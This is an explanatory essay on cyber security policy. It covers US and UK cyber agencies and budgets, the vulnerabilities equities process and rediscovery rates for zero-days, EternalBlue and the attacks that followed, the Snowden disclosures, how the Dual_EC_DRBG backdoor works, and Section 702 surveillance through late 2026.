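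In October 2016 Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre, which handles the public side of cyber security, inside GCHQ, the intelligence agency equivalent to the NSA. The centre combined GCHQ's security arm with the national computer emergency team and some smaller units. It publishes advice, helps victims of serious attacks and runs services such as a filter that stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious sites. It doesn't command forces or regulate companies. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence have run together since 2020, carries out offensive operations.

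The American equivalent of the British centre is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. CISA has no spies of its own, so it depends on the NSA and others to pass on what they learn, whereas the British centre's staff work in the same organization as the people who intercept attackers' messages. But companies that call the British centre for help must trust a branch of a spy agency, and that agency has its own reasons to keep some software flaws secret. Britain reduced the trust problem by giving the centre its own name, chief and office in central London.

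Ciaran Martin, the centre's first chief, warned in a 2020 lecture against treating cyberspace mainly as a place to fight and argued that more secure technology should come before offensive weapons. It is hard to say whether the British arrangement has made Britain safer, because the two countries differ in size, enemies and much else. The arrangement does show that a government can use intelligence for civilian defence without putting a general in charge.

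### What the money buys

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Pentagon requested nearly $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, compared with about $15.1 billion the year before.

| Part of the military request for 2027 | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $12.1 billion | Protecting the military's own networks, weapons, infrastructure and supply chain; new encryption |
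| Operations: Cyber Command | $4.1 billion | The command's share of cyberspace operations, both defensive and offensive |
| Operations: others | $3.6 billion | The armed services and agencies such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Research and development | $0.6 billion | Tools for both security and operations |

Well over half of the request is therefore for protecting the military's own systems. Some of this is work on old equipment, which *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes as a current priority. Bray (2016), an air force officer, complained in *A Cyber Pearl Harbor?* that alarmism was drawing money into the wrong areas and urged a focus on security. The Pentagon has largely adopted that focus for its own systems.

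These figures do not show the cost of offence because the operations budget does not separate attack from defence. Its categories are the Cyber Mission Force, the command's headquarters and "all other" operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, lists defence first among the four purposes of Cyber Command's equipment purchases. Totals also vary with what people count. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* puts the same year's request at $11.3 billion, with $2.1 billion for Cyber Command.

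CISA had just under $2.9 billion in 2025 to protect civilian government networks, help the operators of critical infrastructure, and provide some physical security and emergency communications. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the White House wants to cut its budget by another $700 million in 2027. That would leave CISA with about $2.2 billion at most, and the military would have at least three and a half times as much for cyber operations alone.

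A fair comparison with the whole $20.5 billion has to include civilian agencies other than CISA, because they also pay to protect their own systems. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* reports that civilian cyber security spending rose by $168 million, or 1.4 per cent, from 2025 to 2026 and would fall back to nearly its 2025 level in 2027. Those figures imply a total of about $12 billion, including CISA's share. So the military and civilian sides of the government spend about the same on protecting themselves. The imbalance is in what they do for everyone else. Power companies and hospitals pay for most of their own security, and CISA, the civilian agency that is supposed to help them, has far less money than the military has for operations.

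Staff numbers have also diverged. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, have left CISA since President Trump returned to office. That leaves just over 2,000 employees, about a third of the number originally planned for the Cyber Mission Force. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people, but Clark and Mannix report that the proposed budget could force 900 more layoffs.

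Rudd also told senators that Cyber Command's forces were ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Some in Congress want a separate armed service to recruit and train cyber forces. Two think tanks estimated that it would cost $10 billion and take at least a year to set up (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed placing the new service under the Army, but the plan narrowly failed in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). The Pentagon prefers its own plan, CYBERCOM 2.0, which would give the existing teams longer training and more specialized careers.

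### Strategy and CISA in late 2026

The White House published a new national cyber strategy in March 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) notes that it is much shorter than the 2018 and 2023 strategies, which were each about 40 pages long. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* criticizes it for giving few concrete steps and points out that much of the implementation plan is classified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short* warns that Cyber Command's support for wars abroad may leave it fewer people to defend infrastructure at home.

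In August the White House went further and authorized private companies to strike foreign targets. Tucker (2026), in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, compares the policy to privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to raid an enemy. The intended targets are criminals, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, explains that criminals and the state are hard to tell apart in Russia. A company that thinks it is disabling a ransomware gang could therefore end up attacking a Russian intelligence operation. The Pentagon was also preparing its own strategy, which officials had said would emphasize offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. Sutton said in September that commanders were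 asking for far more cyber operations than the force could supply.

Meanwhile CISA, which had lost staff to cuts, issued a strategy in October that concentrates on threats to critical infrastructure and sets a year-long timetable for reviewing its services, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. It had already reduced its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*. Michael LoSapio, President Trump's nominee to run CISA, is the head of information security at the data company Palantir and was due before a Senate committee on 19 November. In August, Democratic members of Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how the staff cuts had affected CISA's work, because little was known about their effects.

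## Software flaws kept secret for attack

To break into a well-defended foreign network, the NSA or Cyber Command may need a zero-day in the software it runs. American hospitals, banks and power companies often run the same software. If the agency reports the flaw, the maker can repair it, which protects the foreign target along with everyone else. Keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed to anyone else who finds it.

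Most hacking doesn't require a zero-day, because many computers lack patches for flaws that are already public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), explains that attackers need zero-days mainly against organizations that install every update. Rob Joyce, the White House's cyber security coordinator in 2017, similarly argued for keeping a few zero-days secret, saying in a White House statement that the country needed some way to act against extremely capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected.

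### How the American government decides

The government set up the vulnerabilities equities process in 2010 to decide which flaws to report. "Equities" is Washington jargon for what each agency has at stake. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. An agency that discovers a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how each choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. If the board votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If it votes for secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw.

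The board includes the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Some members mainly want to use flaws and others mainly want to fix them, but all are government bodies. Civil liberties groups objected that nobody on the board represented the public.

The board's revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), requires agencies to disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the intelligence the flaw could provide and whether the government could get it another way. It also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had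 known about the flaw.

The charter gives no formula for combining these. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge such risks, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

The process has two large exemptions. Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, for a price that Ablon and Bogart estimate at about $1 million. The FBI said it could not submit the method because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to other customers has good reason to insist on secrecy, so the first exemption covers some of the flaws that other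 people are most likely to have.

For years officials did not follow their own rules. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cyber security, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and doing so internally. The process was classified until 2014. The White House published the revised charter in November 2017, after attackers used lost American hacking tools in what The Washington Times (2017) called "wide-scale cyberattacks".

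### The published figures

The latest published figures are for fiscal year 2023, when agencies disclosed 39 flaws, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The board had considered ten of these in earlier years and kept them secret. The office could not say how many of the 39 had been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

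The office did not publish how many flaws the board kept, how long it had kept the ten, or how many flaws bypassed the board. Officials had previously said that more than 90 per cent of cases ended in disclosure. If that was still true in 2023, the board kept only about four of the flaws it considered that year. But kept flaws can accumulate, and four flaws in Windows could matter more than 39 in obscure programs. Congress requires these annual reports, but the rest of the process is only policy, so a president can change the default without new legislation.

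### The chance that someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret does little harm to the public if nobody else will ever find it. Researchers use the term "rediscovery" for a second party finding the same flaw independently. Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of how often this happens.

Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of vulnerability researchers they called BUSBY. They checked whether anyone outside the group had since made each underlying flaw public. In a typical year, outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, although a quarter became public within about 18 months.

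*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same software flaw. It examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 21.9 per cent for Android and 12.7 per cent overall. The first version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed many duplicates of its own. Herr, Schneier and Morris corrected this after checking the records by hand.

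BUSBY's exploits probably resemble what an intelligence agency keeps, but there are few of them and outsiders can't examine the data. Herr and colleagues published their data, but many of the bugs in it might be useless for spying, and they acknowledge that they can't say how their rates apply to the NSA's collection. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a seller of exploits said the average shelf life was closer to one year. The few exploits BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gives the seller's estimate some support.

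### Keeping a flaw for five years

If the chance of rediscovery is *p* each year, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Estimate | Chance in one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly count | 5.7% | 25% |
| Ablon and Bogart, from median lifespan | about 13% | about 50% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 44% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 12.7% | 49% |
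| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 71% |

Suppose a flaw would cause $1 billion of damage if someone else found it, and that reporting it now would prevent all of it. Keeping the flaw secret for five years has an expected cost of $250 million at the lowest rate of rediscovery and $710 million at the highest. The intelligence it provides would have to be worth more than that to justify keeping it. The example overstates the cost in real cases, because many people who find a flaw report it instead of using it, and reporting doesn't protect users who never install the patch.

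The RAND study gives two quite different estimates of how quickly secret flaws become public. The median flaw became public after 5.07 years, so about half were public within five years, twice as many as the well-known figure of 5.7 per cent a year implies. The difference probably arises because the yearly figure includes flaws whose fate was unknown and flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the lifespan estimate leaves both out. The lifespan estimate implies a rate close to the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found.

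Multiplying yearly rates may also mislead. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that nobody else reports in the first few months may be hard to find. But people mostly stop reporting a flaw once the software's maker has patched it, so the data can't show how many would have found it later.

Neither study measures how often foreign agencies find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what critics fear most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's study, which measured how often flaws become public. China's government also learns of flaws from companies, which it requires to report them.

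Ablon and Bogart also consider that two searchers may rarely find the same flaw because software contains so many, in which case fixing one does little to protect users. This is a reasonable argument for keeping flaws secret, but an agency would also give up less by reporting one, because it could find another. BUSBY's researchers typically needed only 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, although finding the flaw usually took longer.

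### How AI changes the odds

Both studies covered a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total.

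There is good reason to expect that people are finding the same flaws, although more searching doesn't by itself prove it. Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws could often be rediscovered if researchers used the same techniques. Companies, criminals and spies can now run the same few AI models on the same code. If this raised the yearly chance of rediscovery to 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent of flaws would stay secret for five years. The 5.7 per cent figure is no longer a safe basis for a decision, although nobody has published a measured rate for 2026.

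The cryptographer Matthew Green expects that governments could run short of exploits if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws first (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Agencies can also use AI to find flaws, which makes a lost one easier to replace. Both effects weaken the case for keeping any particular flaw for years, and they make an annual review look slow. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government has to change the process because AI will find so many flaws.

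### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw the NSA kept was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could make a computer run their code by sending it a specially written message, with no password and no click from the user. The NSA's exploit for it was called EternalBlue. The flaw's discovery date isn't public, but former NSA employees told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One compared it to "fishing with dynamite", and some said colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. For part of that time, the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it held, and there is no public record of whether the board ever considered this one.

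In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools and offering others for sale. How it got them is still not publicly known. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April.

The WannaCry ransomware followed on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers and infected more than 200,000. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped it that day by registering a web address that the program checked before locking a computer's files. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The British government put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

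On 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread through two related NSA exploits, one of which was EternalBlue, and through passwords it stole from infected computers. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

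### Secrecy and unpatched computers

North Korea and Russia carried out the attacks, and Microsoft wrote the faulty code. The NSA's share of the blame depends on what would have happened if it had reported the flaw years earlier.

Organizations that had not installed the patch deserve much of the blame for WannaCry. The patch blocked the exploit and had been available for 59 days. Old software was not the main obstacle, since the security company Kaspersky found that about 98 per cent of infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free. But hospitals have to test updates before installing them on equipment that patients depend on, and two months is not long for that. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, organizations would have had about five years to install a patch, and probably far fewer would have failed to do so.

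By the time NotPetya struck, users had had a worldwide warning and 105 days to install the patch, so delay was harder to excuse. But patching also mattered less, because NotPetya could use stolen passwords to get into patched computers. It might have done great damage even without EternalBlue, so it would be wrong to blame the NSA's secrecy for the whole $10 billion in losses.

The NSA also failed to protect the exploit. Criminals who learn of a flaw from a patch still have to work out how to attack it, but the Shadow Brokers gave them a tool that the NSA had used for years. Herr and colleagues cite the theft as a separate reason to reconsider which flaws the government keeps. Neither study's estimate includes the risk of theft, which can expose a whole collection of flaws at once, while rediscovery usually exposes one at a time. At RAND's lowest rediscovery rate, a flaw has a three in four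 chance of staying secret for five years, and there is no public evidence that anyone independently found EternalBlue's flaw in that time.

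## The Snowden disclosures and the loss of trust

The NSA had suffered a large leak before the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents. The documents described how the agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, gained access to internet companies' data and to the cables that carry internet traffic, and tried to weaken encryption. Three months earlier, at a public hearing, Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and added "not wittingly".

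### Telephone records

The fullest public account of the telephone programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. According to the report, certain companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records listed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

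Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to just over a million others.

The programme began after 11 September 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Until August 2013, after the leak, no judge had written an opinion explaining why that section covered records of almost everyone's calls.

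### Internet companies and cables

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and compel American companies to help. Under PRISM, the government gives a company such as Google or Microsoft an identifier, like an email address, and the company hands over that account's messages. Early news reports suggested that the NSA could search the companies' servers directly, but the companies denied this and later official accounts did not support it. "Upstream" collection takes phone and web traffic from the internet's infrastructure, as TechNewsWorld explains. Both methods pick up Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the FBI could search for those messages by an American's name without a warrant.

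Other documents described collection abroad, outside Section 702. GCHQ tapped transatlantic cables, and together with the NSA it copied traffic from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their overseas data centres. While Google was answering legal demands for data, the NSA was also taking data without telling the company.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

The NSA also ran the SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost $250 million a year. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial products and influencing technical standards, according to *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014). The best-documented suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006.

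Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess. A computer collects a little true randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and a generator stretches it into many numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state, from which it calculates each output and then a new state. Some outputs travel openly over the network and others become secret keys, so an eavesdropper must not be able to work back from an output to the state.

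Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added to one another. Adding *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. This is quick to calculate, but finding *s* from *sP* is practically impossible. If *s* is the current state and *x*( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate, the generator computes:

- output = *x*(*sQ*)
- next state = *x*(*sP*)

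Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a secret number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From an output, that person can use the equation of the curve to recover the point *sQ*, and then multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so the designer can now predict every later output, including the keys.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers on a clock with 101 hours, where 101 counts as 0. Let *Q* be 7 and *d* be 5, so *P* is 35. If the state is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84 and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which is 16 on this clock. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees only the output can compute 84 × 5 = 420, which gives the same next state, 16. Anyone can work out *d* in this example, but on a real elliptic curve only someone who knew it from the start would have it.

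The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against later data. Checkoway and colleagues tested how practical this was in software that encrypts web traffic. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether anyone has *d*, so they substituted their own constants. With a small computing cluster, they broke one product of the security company RSA in under three seconds. Another RSA product took about an hour, and Microsoft's took between one and three hours. The certified version of OpenSSL was safe only because a bug stopped it from running the generator.

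### Whether the NSA planted the back door

The mathematics proves only that the designer could have kept a key. The evidence of intent is strong but circumstantial. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces a 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q* and had forbidden him to discuss the idea publicly. That method would have made it much harder for the designer to know *d*. The published standard let users choose their own points, but products that did so could not get government certification.

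Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept the generator in its standard anyway, and RSA kept it as a default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment. NIST removed the generator from its standard in April 2014.

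In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that someone had secretly altered the code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with a constant, *Q*, that Juniper had chosen, and in 2012 the intruder had replaced it with another. Anyone who knew the secret matching the new *Q* could then read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was encrypted. The intruder only had to change this constant and did not have to design a back door.

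### Terrorism and cyber defence as justifications

Officials defended the telephone programme almost entirely as a way of finding terrorists, and the court's orders limited searches to numbers linked to terrorism. Section 702 has broader purposes. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and, since 2024, the drug trade, and adds that cyber security targets may fall under any of these. In 2012 the Justice Department secretly let the NSA search upstream traffic for internet addresses and pieces of malicious code linked to foreign governments' hacking. The New York Times and ProPublica revealed this in 2015, using Snowden's documents.

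The backlash was therefore mainly against the securitization of terrorism, and is poor evidence that the public had rejected warnings of cyber catastrophe. It affected cyber security because the NSA handled both counterterrorism surveillance and cyber security, and its director, General Alexander, also led Cyber Command. When he asked companies to share more threat information with the government, they had reason to wonder what else the NSA would do with it. Weakening encryption is also very hard to defend as cyber security, since it exposed American users to anyone who found or replaced the key.

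The telephone programme is a difficult case for securitization theory because the audience accepted the threat without being told about the measure. After 2001, Congress agreed that terrorism called for exceptional powers, and it extended Section 215 twice while the programme was running. But the public could not tell from the law's text that the NSA was using it to collect nearly everyone's records. PCLOB concluded that the government should have made this clear before the renewals.

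### Whether the programmes worked

PCLOB found that the telephone records had "minimal value". After classified briefings, its members could not identify one threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin who had sent money to a Somali militant group. Moalin was not planning an attack, and PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The records mostly supplied extra leads about known suspects, which the FBI could usually get by other means, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

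PCLOB saw no evidence of deliberate abuse, but it concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme and recommended ending it. Two of the five members disagreed.

The same five people were much more favourable six months later in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). They found that PRISM was clearly lawful and that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from Section 702. According to The Washington Times (2014), they reviewed about 20 cases in which this information had helped an existing investigation and about 30 in which it had started one. They probably judged the two programmes differently because Section 702 collects the messages of people whom analysts have individually chosen, whereas the telephone programme collected everyone's records first. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil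 Liberties Union called the report "very weak" because it underestimated the effect of storing and searching so many Americans' messages.

PCLOB split over those searches. In 2023 its three Democratic members recommended that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' communications, as Eric Tucker of the Associated Press reported. Biden administration officials said requiring approval could slow urgent investigations.

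The 2026 report on Section 702 shows that FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau tightened its rules and Congress required more approvals and audits. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. NSA information obtained under Section 702 appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. That figure shows how much officials use the programme, but not what they would not learn without it, which was the test that the telephone records programme failed.

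The 2026 report also has less authority than the earlier ones. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that all but one of PCLOB's members had been removed the year before. Staff wrote the report, and no quorum of members voted on it. The Cato Institute (2026) called it a "solo publication" by the remaining member, Beth Williams. The figures may well be right, but the board had no other members who could dissent.

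### Reading habits and lost business

PCLOB expected the telephone programme to discourage journalists' sources and political groups from speaking freely, but it did not measure this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tried to measure a similar effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). Penney compared monthly page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013. Views fell by about 20 per cent. They had been rising before the disclosures and declined afterwards, while comparison groups of other articles did not show the same pattern.

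The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also explain some of the fall, since it probably sent readers to these pages shortly before the disclosures. The available page counts also left out the growing number of people who read on phones. The comparison articles help more with the missing phone readers than with the effect of the bombing. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government, which makes Penney's result more believable, though 20 per cent may be too high. Both studies measured what happened when people learned about surveillance, so officials could reply that the leak caused the harm, but that defence works only if the public never finds out about the surveillance.

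Estimates of lost business are much weaker. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted that American cloud computing companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. It relied mainly on a survey in which 10 per cent of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and it assumed that the companies would lose 10 to 20 per cent of the foreign market. An analyst at Forrester put the possible loss at $180 billion by also counting American customers and foreign providers.

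Neither figure measured actual sales. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, although it might have grown faster without the disclosures. Individual losses are easier to confirm. Germany's government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014. After learning that the NSA had spied on its president, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal, but the Swedish jets were also cheaper, so surveillance was only part of the reason.

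### Courts, legislation and encryption

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection of telephone records. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the companies and required the NSA to request them using specific, court-approved search terms. The new system still brought in more than 500 million records in 2017, including duplicates. It also delivered records the agency had no right to receive. The NSA deleted what it had collected and shut the system down in early 2019. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the system had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have. Section 215 expired in March 2020.

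European judges had more effect on companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that allowed thousands of companies to make such transfers. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court. Many companies continued transferring data under standard contracts, and in 2023 Irish regulators fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for doing so.

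President Biden responded to the 2020 ruling in October 2022 with an executive order that required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and listed twelve objectives that could justify it. The European Commission approved a third agreement in 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025. The Commission had relied partly on PCLOB's oversight, so the removal of PCLOB members raises doubts about the basis for its approval. A later president can also revoke the order.

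Engineers and companies acted faster than legislators. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, agreed to treat mass surveillance as an attack that its designs should resist. Firefox loaded roughly a quarter of pages over encrypted connections in early 2014 and more than four-fifths by 2020. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, since free certificates and Google's search rankings also encouraged sites to encrypt.

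Encrypting a connection makes upstream collection less useful but doesn't affect PRISM, because the company at the other end can still read the message. WhatsApp prevented this for its users in 2016 with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Agencies that want such messages increasingly have to break into the phone, which gives them another reason to keep zero-days secret.

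### Section 702 in late 2026

The backlash ended the bulk collection of telephone records, but governments kept most of their other surveillance powers, with clearer legal authority. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 explicitly authorized bulk interception that GCHQ had previously carried out under obscure older laws, and required judges' approval. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the old British system unlawful but accepted that bulk interception could be legal with adequate safeguards. The number of American Section 702 targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 292,000 in 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* describes a further rise.

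Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. The 2024 law permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, a practice the government had stopped in 2017, but it also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. A proposal to require warrants for searching the collected data for information about Americans failed in the House on a tied vote. Surveillance had returned to ordinary politics in that legislators now argued about it in public, and they mostly chose to keep it.

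That changed in 2026, when privacy-minded Republicans defeated five-year and 18-month extensions in April. Congress then passed a second stopgap, for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Democratic support collapsed because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The House rejected another extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had expected in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

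Collection did not stop, because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Wyden said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. Supporters of the programme hoped to renew it before the new, Democratic-controlled Congress took office, and Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly and warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" if it waited until 2027.

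## How hacking laws and export controls deterred security research

The NSA has legal authority to look for flaws in other people's software, but independent researchers usually do so without anyone's permission, under laws meant to stop criminals. Yet in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues credited independent researchers with finding the vast majority of critical vulnerabilities.

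### Why research can look like an attack

Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera and wants to know whether strangers can watch through it. The manufacturer has encrypted the camera's software, so the researcher breaks the encryption to read the code. The code suggests that the manufacturer's server will send video from any customer's camera to anyone who supplies its serial number. To check, the researcher uses the serial number of a friend's camera, with the friend's permission, and sees the friend's kitchen.

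A stalker would take the same steps as the researcher and leave the same server logs. The researcher differs only in having a good motive and in telling the manufacturer afterwards. The friend's agreement doesn't settle whether the research is legal, because the server belongs to the manufacturer. Breaking the encryption may violate copyright law, getting into the server may be a computer crime, and the app's terms of service probably forbid both. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) adds trade secrets, electronic privacy law and export controls to these legal risks.

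### The American laws and how they changed

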